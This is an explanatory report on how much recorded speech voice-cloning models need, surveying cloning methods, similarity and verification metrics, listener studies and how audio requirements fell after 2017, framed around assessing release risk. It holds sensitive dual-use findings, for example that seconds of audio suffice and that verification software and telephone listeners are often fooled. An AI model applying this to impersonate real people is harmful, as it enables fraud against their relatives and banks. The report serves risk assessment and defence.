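# How much recorded speech is needed to clone a voice, and what this means for releasing speech models

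## How voice cloning works and why the amount of audio matters

Voice cloning uses a computer model to produce new speech in a particular person's voice. The user supplies text and a recording of that person, called the reference audio, and the model returns the text spoken in that voice. Models used to need long recordings. *Neural Voice Cloning with a Few Samples* (Arık, Chen and colleagues, 2018) put the requirement at about 20 hours for a model of one speaker, and at about 20 minutes per person for a model covering 108 speakers. Many models now work from a few seconds of audio.

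Before releasing a voice-cloning model, a developer has to consider whose voices strangers could clone with it, which depends on how much audio the model needs. If it needs 20 hours of clean speech, few people other than professional narrators have enough on record. If it needs 20 minutes, politicians, lecturers and podcasters do too. If it needs only a few seconds, so does almost anyone who has recorded a voicemail greeting or spoken in a video that other people can watch.

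Needing little audio also makes voice cloning useful. *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) suggests using it for people who have lost their voice, and so cannot record much new material, and for speech translation that keeps the original speaker's voice. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (Sun, Yang and Lyu, 2026) adds dubbing, accessibility tools and personal assistants.

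### Text-to-speech and voice conversion

Most cloning systems are text-to-speech systems that speak in a particular person's voice. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) divides such a system into three parts. A text-analysis stage expands numbers and abbreviations and turns spelling into phonemes, the distinct sounds of a language. An acoustic model then predicts the speech's pitch, timing, loudness and timbre (the quality that distinguishes two voices singing the same note). Finally, a vocoder turns these predictions into a sound wave. Cloning mostly concerns the acoustic model, although many newer models merge the stages.

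Voice conversion starts from speech instead of text. One person talks, and the software separates the words and intonation from the sound of that person's voice, then rebuilds the utterance in the target's voice. As Arık and colleagues point out, a conversion system does not have to handle text it has never seen. The person talking also supplies much of the timing and intonation, so the reference audio has to supply less.

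### Three ways to take on a voice

Fine-tuning, the oldest of the three methods, trains an existing model further on recordings of one speaker. Arık and colleagues write a multi-speaker model as a function f(t; W, e), where t is the text, W is the parameters that all speakers share, and e is a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that summarises how one voice sounds. To add a speaker, the developer takes recordings with transcripts, uses the model to generate speech from each transcript, measures how much the result differs from the real recording, and adjusts the model's numbers to reduce the difference. The developer repeats this process for hundreds of steps or more.

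The developer can tune only the embedding e, which had 128 numbers in these experiments, or also tune the model's weights W, which had about 25 million. Tuning both can capture far more of a voice, but with one short recording the model tends to overfit, which means it fits details peculiar to that recording and does badly on other sentences. More audio reduces this problem. On a four-point scale of similarity, listeners' scores for whole-model tuning rose from 2.59 with one sample to 3.16 with ten, while scores for tuning the embedding alone rose from 2.66 to 2.95.

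Later systems need less training because they freeze the main model and train only a small add-on. *Alania-2* (Saygili, Kaplaner and colleagues, 2026), a report on a commercial Turkish system, describes doing this with one to five minutes of speech and about two minutes of computation. More speech is not always better. For one speaker, an add-on trained on 580 seconds matched the voice less well than one trained on 78 seconds, probably because the shorter material came from a session closer to the test recording.

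The second method conditions the model on a speaker embedding computed from the clip, without changing the model's parameters. In the system of Jia and colleagues, a speaker encoder network cuts the reference audio into overlapping windows of 0.8 seconds, computes 256 numbers for each window, and averages them across windows. The text-to-speech network receives this average along with the text at every step. The encoder was trained separately to decide whether two recordings come from the same person, so its embeddings are closer together for recordings of one person than for recordings of different people.

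A few seconds of speech capture much of a voice because an average of this kind stabilizes quickly. The average also has a fixed size, which limits how much it can hold, so extra audio eventually stops helping. Similarity in this system stopped improving at about 5 seconds, which Jia and colleagues attribute to the embedding's small capacity. A larger summary raises the limit. In *RSE-TTS*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) compress the clip into eight vectors of 768 numbers each and still saw gains at 24 seconds.

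The third method treats the reference audio as a prompt and has the model continue from it. The best-known early example is VALL-E, a Microsoft model that Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers*, trained on 60,000 hours of English from about 7,000 speakers. It works as follows:

1. An audio codec, a program that compresses sound, turns each second of the clip into 75 frames of eight codes. Three seconds become 225 frames, or 1,800 codes.
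2. The model receives the phonemes of the clip's transcript followed by those of the new text, together with the codes of the clip, as though it had already generated them.
3. One network predicts the first code of each new frame, frame after frame, much as a language model predicts the next word. A second network fills in the other seven.
4. The codec turns the new codes back into sound.

The model keeps the voice because recordings in its training data normally continue with the same person talking. For the same reason, it reproduces the emotion of the clip and the echo of the room. The model does not compress the clip into a summary, so even a short clip provides a lot of detail. Long clips cause problems because they take up room that the model needs for new speech, as Ma and colleagues note. The Turkish system skipped about half of every text in this mode once the reference clip reached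 20 seconds.

Many systems combine the two routes. *MiniMax-Speech* (2025) describes a model with a speaker encoder and an optional prompt, and uses "zero-shot" only for cloning with the encoder alone. The term more commonly covers any cloning from reference audio without further training, by either route.

### What a short clip carries and what the model fills in

Phoneticians divide the cues to a speaker's identity into two groups, which *Analyzing and Improving Speaker Similarity Assessment for Speech Synthesis* (Carbonneau, van Niekerk and colleagues, 2025) calls anatomical and behavioural. The shape of the throat, mouth and nose determines the anatomical cues, timbre and pitch range, and both can be heard in almost any stretch of voiced speech. Behavioural cues, which include rhythm, accent and the way a person runs words together, emerge only over many words. At an ordinary 150 words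 a minute, a three-second clip holds seven or eight words, which leave out many of the sounds of English and most of the contexts in which each sound changes.

Speaker embeddings show the same split. Carbonneau and colleagues could predict average pitch and voice quality from a voice's embedding, but largely failed to predict speaking rate, the length of sounds and variation in pitch. Judging by ear, Jia and colleagues report that clones kept the speaker's gender, pitch and resonance but lost some of the characteristic melody.

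A clip records how the person was speaking at that moment, and some models copy this closely. Ma and colleagues gave their model a fast and a slow reading of the same passage by the same speakers. Compared with a normal reading, the fast one made the output 7.0 percent shorter and the slow one made it 13.4 percent longer. The model in *ARCHI-TTS* (2026) is built to set the length of the new speech by the pace of the clip, so a sentence with twice as much text as the clip lasts twice as long. A clone made this way from three seconds of hurried speech will always sound hurried, because the clip is a single sample of the person's delivery and captures little of their range.

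Everything else comes from training. A model trained on thousands of speakers can predict how a certain kind of voice will pronounce a word that isn't in the clip, and its predictions improve with more speakers. When Jia and colleagues increased the number of speakers used to train their encoder from 2,400 to 18,000, the average similarity rating rose from 2.43 to 3.03 out of 5.

A system with little training on different voices can need more audio from the person it clones. *kNN Retrieval for Simple and Effective Zero-Shot Multi-speaker Text-to-Speech*, by El Hajal, Kulkarni and colleagues, describes a system whose text model was trained on a single speaker. To clone another voice, the system replaces each small slice of speech with the closest-matching slices from the target speaker's recordings. It needs about 30 seconds of those recordings before the result is intelligible, presumably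 because they have to contain the right sounds.

The guesses a model makes from its training lean towards the average. Sun and colleagues describe models whose speech sounds human but loses the speaker's individual traits, and whose accents slip on rare words. Wang and colleagues attribute VALL-E's weaker results on one set of speakers to the variety of their accents, which the audiobooks in its training data covered poorly. So the amount of audio needed probably differs from person to person, and a voice similar to many in the training data should need less.

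### How researchers measure a clone

The speaker similarity score compares two recordings through their embeddings. If these are a and b, the score is the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

The numerator multiplies the two embeddings entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator multiplies their lengths. The maximum score is 1. For two-number embeddings a = (3, 4) and b = (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is √(3² + 4²) = 5, so the score is 24/25 = 0.96. If b is (4, −3) instead, the score is 0.

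A similarity score is hard to interpret without others from the same embedding model, because each model has its own typical range. With the model that Wang and colleagues used, two real recordings of one person averaged 0.754. VALL-E scored 0.585, which fell to 0.236 when they withheld the clip from its first network.

The score also depends on which recording the clone is compared with. *Selective Classifier-free Guidance for Zero-shot Text-to-speech* (2025) describes the usual practice as comparing it with the reference audio itself. That can raise a model's score for copying the sound of the microphone and the mood of the clip, which may help explain how *MiniMax-Speech* scored 0.799 on Chinese when real recordings scored 0.750. Ma and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of clip length by using a different recording of the same person.

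The mean opinion score, or MOS, is the average of listeners' ratings on a scale of 1 to 5. Researchers ask for ratings of naturalness and similarity separately, and the two can differ. In one of the tests by Jia and colleagues, cloned speech of speakers outside the training data scored 4.20 for naturalness and 3.28 for similarity. Pairs of real recordings scored 4.67 for similarity when both were of the same person, 2.25 when they were of two people of the same gender, and 1.15 when they were of a man and a woman. The clones' similarity score was slightly less than halfway from the score for two people of the same gender to the score for the same person.

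Speaker verification software decides whether a recording comes from the person it is supposed to come from. It computes a similarity score and accepts any recording that scores above a set threshold. Raising the threshold rejects more impostors but also more genuine speakers. Suppose a tester runs 100 genuine and 100 impostor attempts. At a threshold of 0.5, the system rejects 2 genuine speakers and accepts 8 impostors, and at 0.6 it rejects 5 and accepts 5. The equal error rate (EER) is the error rate at the threshold where the system rejects genuine speakers as often as it accepts impostors, which is 5 percent in this example.

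Saygili and colleagues' service checks that a voice's owner is present before it fine-tunes a clone. At a threshold of 0.45, the check rejected 0.5 percent of genuine readings and accepted 0.45 percent of impostor pairs. The 0.5 percent figure is unreliable because it is based on 84 pairs, and a single rejection among them would be 1.2 percent.

In cloning research, a low EER can mean that the clones are good or bad, depending on what the tester compared. Jia and colleagues matched clones against the real voices of several people, so their low EER of about 5 percent means that the clones were usually closest to the right person's voice. Other researchers test whether the software can tell clones of a person from real recordings of that person. In that test, as Carbonneau and colleagues explain, an EER of 0 percent means that the clones are easy to tell apart from the real recordings, and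 50 percent means that the software does no better than chance.

The length of a recording can itself skew the equal error rate (EER). Carbonneau and colleagues split each speaker's real recordings into short and long ones and got an EER between 30 and 39 percent. It should have been 50 percent, because both groups contained the same voice.

### Accepted minimum, plateau and audio threshold

Statements that a model "needs" so many seconds of audio can refer to any of three quantities.

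The accepted minimum is the shortest clip a product will take, and the company chooses it. Saygili and colleagues accept clips of 3 seconds or longer but recommend 20 to 30 seconds, because the similarity score rose from 0.56 at 5 seconds to between 0.64 and 0.67 at 20 to 30 seconds.

The plateau is the length at which quality stops rising, and it varies widely with the model and the measure. *Adding Voice Cloning to Text-to-Audio-Video Models* (2026) reports a plateau at about 4 seconds, *MambaVoiceCloning* (2026) reports one at 6 to 8 seconds, and the retrieval system of El Hajal and colleagues reaches its plateau at around a minute. Quality at the plateau can also be low. The embedding system of Jia and colleagues levelled off within 5 seconds at a rating far below that of real recordings, so no clip is long enough for that system to match them.

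The audio threshold is the shortest reference audio with which a model meets a stated criterion of success, such as convincing a given listener. It may be well below the plateau, since a clone may be good enough to deceive before its quality stops improving. The threshold also depends on the criterion. Suppose a service accepts recordings as short as 3 seconds, and the quality of its clones levels off at 20 seconds. Its clones might fool a new colleague on the telephone with 4 seconds of audio and a sister with 12, but might not fool a particular verification system with a recording of any length.

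How closely a clone matches the original voice also depends on the speaker. Listeners rated the similarity of VALL-E's clones, each made from three seconds of audio, at 4.38 for a set of audiobook readers (real recordings scored 4.5) and 3.81 for the set with more varied accents (real recordings scored 4.29). "Three seconds" is only the length of the test clip, so a developer who quotes it for such a model still has to say for which speakers the clone succeeded and by what criterion.

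## Deciding what counts as a convincing clone

Because the audio threshold depends on the criterion of success, a tester first has to decide who or what the clone must convince.

In *VIPBench*, Tang and Groh (2026) tested the same voice clones on both people and software. They used a commercial system, Cartesia Sonic 3, to clone the voices of 100 American public figures from interview and podcast recordings averaging about 12 seconds. They paired each clone with a different real recording of the same person. The four best speaker verification models matched clones to the right person with equal error rates of 3.0 to 4.6 percent. Human listeners were much harder to convince, and in 41 percent of their answers they judged the clone and the real speaker to be different people.

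Twelve seconds of speech is therefore enough for this system if a clone only has to be matched to the speaker by good software. If most listeners have to judge that the clone and the speaker are the same person, 58 percent of the clones succeed. If clones have to do as well as real recordings, the system falls short, because listeners answered "same" for 69 percent of pairs of real recordings and only 59 percent of pairs that included a clone.

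### Similarity scores

The speaker similarity score is the easiest criterion to apply because it requires no listeners and gives the same result every time. A tester picks a threshold and counts every clone that scores above it as a success.

It is difficult to pick a score that counts as convincing because each embedding model has its own scale. Tang and Groh ran eleven speech models on the same 9,800 pairs of recordings. From their results, the average score works out to about 0.95 for x-vector, 0.74 for resemblyzer and roughly 0.4 for ECAPA-TDNN. A score of 0.7 would therefore be low for x-vector but high for ECAPA-TDNN. Scores from papers that use different embedding models cannot be compared, even if both papers call them "speaker similarity".

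A single model's scores also differ from what people hear. In *VoxSim*, Ahn, Kim and colleagues had twelve people rate about 41,600 pairs of real recordings from YouTube, on a scale from 1 (definitely different speakers) to 6 (definitely the same speaker). ECAPA-TDNN's scores had a correlation of 0.768 with the ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The correlation fell to 0.512 on recordings from a 2018 voice conversion contest, which included artificial speech. There, the scores account for only about a quarter of the variation in ratings (0.512² ≈ 0.26). Some of the remaining variation is noise, since only one person rated some of the contest pairs.

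A model that is better at verification is not necessarily better at predicting ratings. A second model, WavLM-ECAPA, had an equal error rate of 0.43 percent on real speech, against 0.96 percent for ECAPA-TDNN, but its correlation with the contest ratings was only 0.439. Ahn and colleagues suggest that this is because the models are trained to separate different people however alike they sound. The twelve raters, by contrast, had an average equal error rate of 17.7 percent when Ahn and colleagues checked their answers against the speakers' true identities. Training the models further on the ratings helped, raising ECAPA-TDNN's correlation from 0.768 to 0.829 on YouTube pairs that it had not seen.

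Tang and Groh worked out, for real recordings, how the share of listeners answering "same" rises with the similarity score. They then applied that relationship to clones and to blends of two cloned voices. For all eleven models, artificial speech with a high score convinced fewer listeners than predicted. A tester who sets the passing score using real recordings will therefore pass some clones that people would reject. Nearly all of the artificial speech came from one system, so the gap may be larger or smaller with other systems.

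Similarity scores are still useful for ranking clones. With a suitable cutoff, resemblyzer agreed with the majority of listeners on 79 percent of pairs, while the average listener agreed with the majority of the other listeners on 73 percent. A tester can use the score to judge which of two clones more people would accept, but not to estimate the share of people who would be fooled.

### Listeners who do not know the speaker

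Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, tested strangers on voice clones of 220 people. The people cloned were all native English speakers living in the United States, and each had recorded responses to 32 prompts, some read aloud and some spoken freely. The researchers cloned each voice from the recordings of the first two prompts, using ElevenLabs' commercial Instant Voice Cloning service. They do not give the length of these recordings, but the clips in their listening tests averaged 5.37 seconds, and two recordings of that length would total about 11 seconds.

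In the identity test, 304 people each heard 40 pairs of clips, plus four checks that they were paying attention. The two clips in a pair contained different words, and the listener had to say whether the same person was speaking in both. Nobody told the listeners that some voices were artificial. To make the test harder, Barrington and colleagues matched each speaker with the person in the dataset whose embedding was closest. These were the results for the three main kinds of pair:

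| Pair | Median share of "same" answers | Range for the middle half of listeners |
|---|---|---|
| Two real clips of one person | 100% | 85.7% to 100% |
| A real clip and a clone of the same person | 83.3% | 69.2% to 100% |
| Real clips of two similar speakers | 11.1% | 0% to 22.2% |

The clones convinced most listeners most of the time, though less reliably than real speech. About 59 percent of listeners answered "same" for every pair of real clips from one person, but only 27 percent did so for every pair with a clone. Listeners were not answering "same" to everything, because the figure for similar speakers was low.

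A normalised same-speaker rate puts the three figures on one scale. Let C be the share of "same" answers for clones, S the share for two real recordings of one person, and D the share for two different people:

rate = (C − D) / (S − D)

A rate of 0 means that listeners accept a clone no more often than a similar-sounding stranger, and a rate of 1 means that they accept it as often as the real person. For Barrington and colleagues' results, the rate is:

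(83.3 − 11.1) / (100 − 11.1) = 72.2 / 88.9 ≈ 0.81

This figure is only a rough guide because all three inputs are medians. A median does not show how far below it the less convinced half of the listeners fell, and a ratio of medians can differ from the ratio of averages. The medians are also coarse because the 40 pairs were spread over six conditions. Each listener judged about seven pairs of each kind, so one answer could change that person's percentage by around 14 points.

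The rate is most useful for comparing tests whose raw results disagree. In Tang and Groh's test, listeners answered "same" for 59.3 percent of clone pairs, far below the 83.3 percent in Barrington and colleagues' test. But they answered "same" for only 69.1 percent of real pairs from one speaker, and for 25.8 percent of pairs from two speakers. The normalised rate is (59.3 − 25.8) / (69.1 − 25.8), or about 0.77, which is close to the 0.81 for Barrington and colleagues' test. Most of the apparent disagreement comes from how listeners judged real speech. Interviews and podcasts vary in microphone, room and mood, which probably made even real recordings of one person sound like two people. The two rates are only roughly comparable, because one uses medians and the other uses averages.

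Sounding like a particular person is different from sounding human, as *The Voiceprint Fallacy* (2026) points out in a discussion of voice recordings as evidence. Barrington and colleagues tested realism separately by asking another 300 people whether single clips were real or artificial. These listeners correctly identified 67.4 percent of the real clips and 60.8 percent of the clones.

Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025), in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, found that listeners did even worse. They used the same ElevenLabs service but gave it about four minutes of speech from each of 40 speakers. Fifty British listeners labelled 58 percent of the clones and 62 percent of the real recordings as human, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment with new listeners, the figures were 70 and 72 percent. As a group, the clones were not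 "hyperrealistic", which means seeming more human than real people do. Researchers have reported that effect for artificial faces.

The two studies also prepared their clips differently, so the extra audio may not fully explain their different results. Lavan and colleagues regenerated any clone that had audible faults and removed breaths and background noise from every clip, including the real ones. Real speech without breaths may sound less human, which would make the clones seem better by comparison.

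The other voices in a test also affect the result. When Lavan and colleagues mixed real recordings with artificial voices that imitated no one in particular, listeners labelled 81 percent of the real recordings as human. When they mixed the same recordings with clones, the figure dropped to 62 percent, presumably because the clones made listeners doubt the real voices too. Under a rule such as "70 percent of listeners must think the clone is human", the real speakers would therefore pass the first test and fail the second.

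Researchers can also ask listeners for a rating instead of a yes or no. *Finding the Human Voice in AI* (Bakkouche, McGhee and colleagues, Interspeech 2025) compared one commercial system, ElevenLabs, with two open-source ones, StyleTTS-2 and XTTS-v2. Each system received 15 seconds of speech from three speakers, two British and one American. British listeners rated how natural the results sounded from 0 to 100, and a separate group rated their similarity to the speaker on the same scale. ElevenLabs did not differ statistically significantly from real speech on either measure, and the other two systems scored lower on both. With three speakers and 27 listeners in the similarity test, the study could have missed a modest difference.

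As a control, Bakkouche and colleagues removed 70 percent of the pitch variation from real recordings of the same speakers. Listeners rated the flattened recordings well below the untouched ones for similarity, and about level with the two open-source clones. The flattened recordings still came from the right person, so a low similarity rating can mean that a clone sounds flat, even if its timbre is right.

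Accent also affects ratings, and it changes which system rates highest. The two open-source systems did worse on British speakers than on the American, which Bakkouche and colleagues attribute to the systems' training data. *Acoustic and perceptual differences between standard and accented speech* (2026) reports a Mandarin test in which listeners rated clones from two other commercial services, AnyVoice and MiniMax, as more similar to the speaker than ElevenLabs clones. AnyVoice and MiniMax did worse on accented speakers than on standard ones, while ElevenLabs showed no reliable difference.

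The wording of the question matters when comparing ratings from different papers. Ahn and colleagues told their raters to ignore the acoustic environment and judge only the voice. The instructions in *VoiceStar* (2025), a report on a text-to-speech model, list "recording condition" among the main things to consider. Copying the echo of the speaker's kitchen would therefore raise a clone's rating under *VoiceStar*'s instructions but not under Ahn and colleagues'.

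### Listeners who know the speaker

A clone that no stranger can detect may be less convincing to someone close to the speaker. A stranger in a listening test can compare the clone only with the other clip, while friends, partners and relatives probably have detailed and stable memories of the speaker's voice from years of hearing it. Lavan and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to these listeners.

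Experiments with real voices support this, but they also show that strangers are sometimes harder to fool. Strangers often mistake two recordings of one person for two people, especially when the person shouts in one and chats in the other. *Familiarity and task context shape the use of acoustic information* (Lavan, Kreitewolf and colleagues, 2021) reviews studies in which people sorted recordings by speaker. Listeners heard more speakers than there were, and those who didn't know the voices overcounted by much more than those who did. A relative may therefore accept a clone with an unusual tone that a stranger would judge to be a different person, yet notice a wrong vowel that the stranger would miss. It isn't safe to assume that fooling relatives always takes a longer clip, or that a test on strangers gives an upper limit on the length needed.

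The same 2021 study compared the two groups directly, using short clips of two characters from the television series *Breaking Bad*. Some listeners had watched at least one season and others had never seen it. Both groups relied on acoustic similarity in the same way when they heard clips in pairs, and differed only when they could sort the whole set as they liked. Knowing a voice may therefore matter less when listeners quickly compare two clips than when they have more freedom. Fans of a series also know its voices less well than they know their family's.

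There is less evidence from clones. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Barnekow and colleagues cloned a professor's voice and played it to people who knew the professor. Those listeners recognised it as a clone in only 37 percent of cases. A clone can therefore fool people who know the speaker, but the experiment covered only one voice, and people may not know a lecturer's voice as well as a sibling's.

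Other studies with familiar voices measured listeners' impressions. Lavan and colleagues (2025) summarise work by Rosi, Soopramanien and McGettigan (2025) in which strangers rated clones as warmer and more competent than recordings of the real speakers. People who knew the voice did not automatically prefer the clone, and their ratings depended on how closely it resembled the person. *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design* (2026) concerns artificial characters that speak in a voice the audience knows. The familiar voice alone did not make a character seem like a continuation of the person, and it made people more aware of the mismatch between the voice and the thing speaking. Telephone callers have no visible body to create that mismatch, so the result has little bearing on calls.

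Voice clones often weaken a speaker's accent. In *Voice "Cloning" is Style Transfer*, Zhou, Bianchi and colleagues cloned 86 non-native speakers of English with three systems and had 177 people rate the clones alongside the originals. The clones sounded warmer, more authoritative and closer to native English, and the raters trusted them more. A stranger might find such a clone more persuasive than the speaker's real voice, but a relative would probably notice the change in accent.

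Speakers can also judge clones of themselves. *It's not a representation of me* (2025) describes a study in which people compared clones of their own voices from two services, ElevenLabs and Speechify. Two-thirds of responses favoured ElevenLabs for quality and accuracy, and some participants described their Speechify clones as polished, with a weaker accent. Speakers know what is missing from a clone, but they are unusual judges because they normally hear their own voice partly through the bones of the skull. A friend's opinion is more relevant to fraudulent calls.

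Listeners may not recognize a famous person's voice. All the speakers in Tang and Groh's main test were public figures, but in 78 percent of trials the listener could not pick the right name from a list of four. Someone testing a clone of a politician's voice therefore has to decide whether it must convince the general public or people who hear that politician every week.

### Speaker verification software

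Tang and Groh tested verification models on 800 pairs, each made up of a real speaker and a clone. In half the pairs, the clone was of the same speaker, and in the other half it was of someone else from the same accent, gender and age group. The four best models had equal error rates of 3.0 to 4.6 percent, which means they accepted about 95 to 97 percent of the same-speaker clones as the right person. On real recordings, the same models had equal error rates of 1.5 to 1.9 percent.

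The result depends heavily on the speaker-recognition model used. Two older or simpler models, resemblyzer and x-vector, had equal error rates of 15 to 16 percent on the clones. They were also bad at telling real people apart, with equal error rates of 11 to 12 percent, so their poor results on clones do not make them safer. A model that is better at recognising a person across different recordings may also more readily recognise that person in a good clone.

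These rates do not show how many clones would pass a bank's voice check. Tang and Groh's equal error rates are calculated with a threshold chosen using the clones themselves, whereas a bank sets its threshold in advance, using customers' real speech. The test also used sound files instead of telephone calls, and the models only compared voices and did not check whether the speech was artificial.

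A service can add a separate detector for artificial speech. ASVspoof, a series of public challenges for researchers who build such detectors, supplies recordings labelled as real or artificial. Fooling a detector and passing speaker verification are different criteria, and a clone may have to meet both. Suppose a verification system accepts 96 percent of clones and a detector misses 10 percent of artificial recordings. If the two failures are unrelated, about 9.6 percent of clones would get through. Reporting only the 96 percent would overstate the danger to that service tenfold, while reporting only the 10 percent would leave out how much the service relies on its detector.

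Tang and Groh suggest that a model trained on listeners' judgements could flag recordings that match the customer's embedding but would sound like someone else to a person. It would not catch clones that match the embedding and also sound like the customer.

### A listener on the telephone

Unlike a volunteer in a listening test, a person who answers the phone has no second recording to compare with, and the caller may already have said who is speaking. An ordinary telephone line also removes the highest and lowest frequencies, which can hide faults in a clone as well as details of the real voice. The listener may be frightened or in a hurry, but can ask questions. Barrington and colleagues found that people judged longer and unscripted clips more accurately, and suggest using open-ended questions to keep a suspicious caller talking.

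In *Can You Tell It's AI?*, Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026) had real people and artificial voices read four short scripts for the opening of a scam call, in calm and urgent tones. Twenty-two listeners judged whether each of the 16 clips was human or artificial, and they were right only 37.5 percent of the time. Most listeners mistook six of the eight artificial clips for human and five of the eight human clips for artificial.

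The test is weak evidence about cloning, because the artificial voices were standard ones from a commercial service and imitated no one. Unlike the target of a scam call, the listeners knew they were judging voices and weren't asked for money. With only two human and two artificial voices, the accuracy below half may reflect those particular voices as much as the listeners. Still, the result suggests that people can't count on recognizing an artificial voice in a scam call.

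Gohsen and colleagues tested whether distraction makes clones harder to detect. They trained clones of four newsreaders, each on at least an hour of speech, and asked 30 people to pick out the clones. In half of the trials, the listeners also had to watch a stream of digits and press a button whenever a 3 followed a 1. Their accuracy was 68 percent without the digits and 66 percent with them, not a significant difference. But the distraction was mild, and 19 of the 30 found the combined task no harder, or even easier, than listening alone, so it poorly approximates the stress of hearing that a relative has been arrested.

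The listeners in these studies may also be better at the task than many people who receive fraudulent calls. Those in Gohsen and colleagues' study were aged 20 to 36. Lavan and colleagues (2025) cite earlier work in which older adults were less sensitive to artificial speech than younger ones and found it more natural.

A fraudulent caller needs the listener to act, and a listener may act without being sure who is calling. Bhatti and colleagues cite research by Tu and colleagues on telephone scams, in which people often did what the caller asked even though they said they were suspicious. The share of people who believe a clone could therefore be lower than the share who would comply with it, or higher, since someone who fully believes the voice may still refuse to send money. A tester who wants to know about compliance has to measure it separately from belief, within limits that protect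 the participants.

### Criteria for a convincing clone

| Who or what the clone must convince | Measure | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| An embedding model | Share of clones above a chosen similarity score | Each model has its own scale, and high-scoring clones convince fewer people than real speech with the same score |
| Strangers judging identity | Share of "same person" answers, normalised with real pairs from the same speaker and from different speakers | Strangers often reject real recordings too, and may miss flaws that a friend would notice |
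| Strangers judging realism | Share of clones that listeners label as human, compared with the share for real recordings | A clone can sound human without sounding like the right person |
| People who know the speaker | Share of clones that friends or relatives accept as the speaker, compared with real recordings | Evidence is scarce, and results for a lecturer or celebrity may not apply to a close relative |
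| Speaker verification software | Share of clones accepted at a threshold set in advance on real speech | The result applies to one system and one threshold, and leaves out any detector for artificial speech |
| A listener on the telephone under pressure | Share of listeners who believe the caller, and separately the share who do what the caller asks | Realistic tests are hard to run ethically, and laboratory distraction is much milder than fear |

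## How much audio successive models have needed

The amount of speech needed to clone a voice fell from minutes to seconds in 2017 and 2018, but has not fallen steadily since. Some models published in 2026 gain almost nothing from more than about 4 seconds of reference audio, while others still improve at 20 seconds or more. The larger change since 2018 is that a clip of the same length now produces a clone much closer to the speaker's real voice.

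### From minutes to seconds

In April 2017, Lyrebird, a start-up in Montreal, announced that it could imitate a voice from one minute of recorded speech. By comparison, VoiceLoop, a research system of the same period, needed tens of minutes of transcribed speech from each new speaker for good results, according to Jia and colleagues. Lyrebird provided sample clips in the voices of American politicians, but no listening test or comparison of different recording lengths, so its announcement doesn't show whether 30 seconds would have worked as well or how much five minutes would have improved the result.

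Arık and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu published measurements the following year. They varied the number of recorded samples instead of the number of seconds, and their fine-tuned models did better with ten samples than with one. Ten sentences of three or four seconds each would come to about half a minute.

The Baidu team also tried a separate encoder network that computes the embedding directly from the recordings, without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning gave slightly better naturalness and similarity, but the encoder took far less time and memory. Jia and colleagues point out that the encoder also produced more natural speech than fine-tuning when it had only one or two utterances.

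Jia and colleagues at Google used the encoder method and measured how clip length affects its results. They cloned voices from VCTK, a collection of recordings of 109 mostly British speakers, using 1 to 10 seconds of reference audio. Both ratings in the table run from 1 to 5, and a lower equal error rate means a better clone.

| Reference audio | Similarity rating | Naturalness rating | Equal error rate |
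|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 2.85 | 4.28 | 17.28% |
| 2 seconds | 3.17 | 4.26 | 11.30% |
| 3 seconds | 3.31 | 4.18 | 10.80% |
| 5 seconds | 3.28 | 4.20 | 10.46% |
| 10 seconds | 3.18 | 4.16 | 11.50% |

Most of the gain came in the first 2 seconds of audio, and Jia and colleagues note that clips of that length already performed close to the best. Similarity peaked at 3 seconds and the equal error rate was lowest at 5, where they place the plateau. Ten-second clips did slightly worse than three-second ones. Naturalness also declined slightly as the clips got longer. Jia and colleagues explain that the utterances used to train the speech generator had a median length of 1.8 seconds, so short clips resembled the training material more closely.

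Jia and colleagues attribute the plateau to the small capacity of the speaker embedding. A one-second clip fills one of the encoder's overlapping 0.8-second windows, a three-second clip fills six, and a ten-second clip fills 24, but the encoder always averages them into a single embedding of 256 numbers. They conclude that a developer has to fine-tune the model to benefit from more than a few seconds of audio.

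The plateau was also well below the rating for real speech. On a scale where 0 percent is the similarity rating for two people of the same gender and 100 percent is the rating for two real clips of one person, the clones scored about 25 percent with 1 second of audio, 44 percent with 3 seconds and 38 percent with 10. Jia and colleagues also gave the verification software the real voices of ten audiobook readers and a clone of each. The software told all 20 apart with an equal error rate of 2.86 percent, and the researchers concluded that the clones resembled their targets but could not pass for them.

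### How three seconds became the usual figure

The figure of three seconds owes much to VALL-E, the Microsoft model that continues from a recorded prompt. Wang and colleagues compared prompts of 3, 5 and 10 seconds for 108 VCTK speakers. They ran the same test on YourTTS, an earlier model, and on real recordings of each speaker. These are the average speaker similarity scores:

| Speech compared with the prompt | 3 seconds | 5 seconds | 10 seconds |
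|---|---|---|---|
| YourTTS | 0.357 | 0.377 | 0.394 |
| VALL-E | 0.382 | 0.423 | 0.484 |
| Real recordings | 0.546 | 0.591 | 0.620 |

VALL-E's score rises by 0.102 as the prompt lengthens from 3 to 10 seconds, and Wang and colleagues conclude that longer prompts produce more similar speech. But the score for real recordings also rises, by 0.074. The score compares each recording with the prompt, and a longer prompt gives the embedding model more speech to analyze, so much of VALL-E's apparent improvement may come from the measurement. The gap between VALL-E's score and the score for real recordings barely changes between 3 and 5 seconds (0.164 and 0.168) and shrinks to 0.136 at 10 seconds.

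The benefit of a longer prompt is even less clear for the 11 of the 108 speakers that YourTTS had not trained on, whose results Wang and colleagues also reported separately. For these speakers, VALL-E scored 0.389, 0.380 and 0.414 at the three prompt lengths, and it fell further short of real speech at 10 seconds than at 3. Eleven speakers are too few to settle how much VALL-E gains from a longer prompt, and the test as a whole leaves this uncertain. It also stopped at 10 seconds, so it cannot show where the gains would end.

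Wang and colleagues chose the three-second length when they designed the experiment, and did not look for the shortest clip that would work. They trained the second of VALL-E's two networks with random three-second segments as prompts, and played listeners only clones made from three-second clips.

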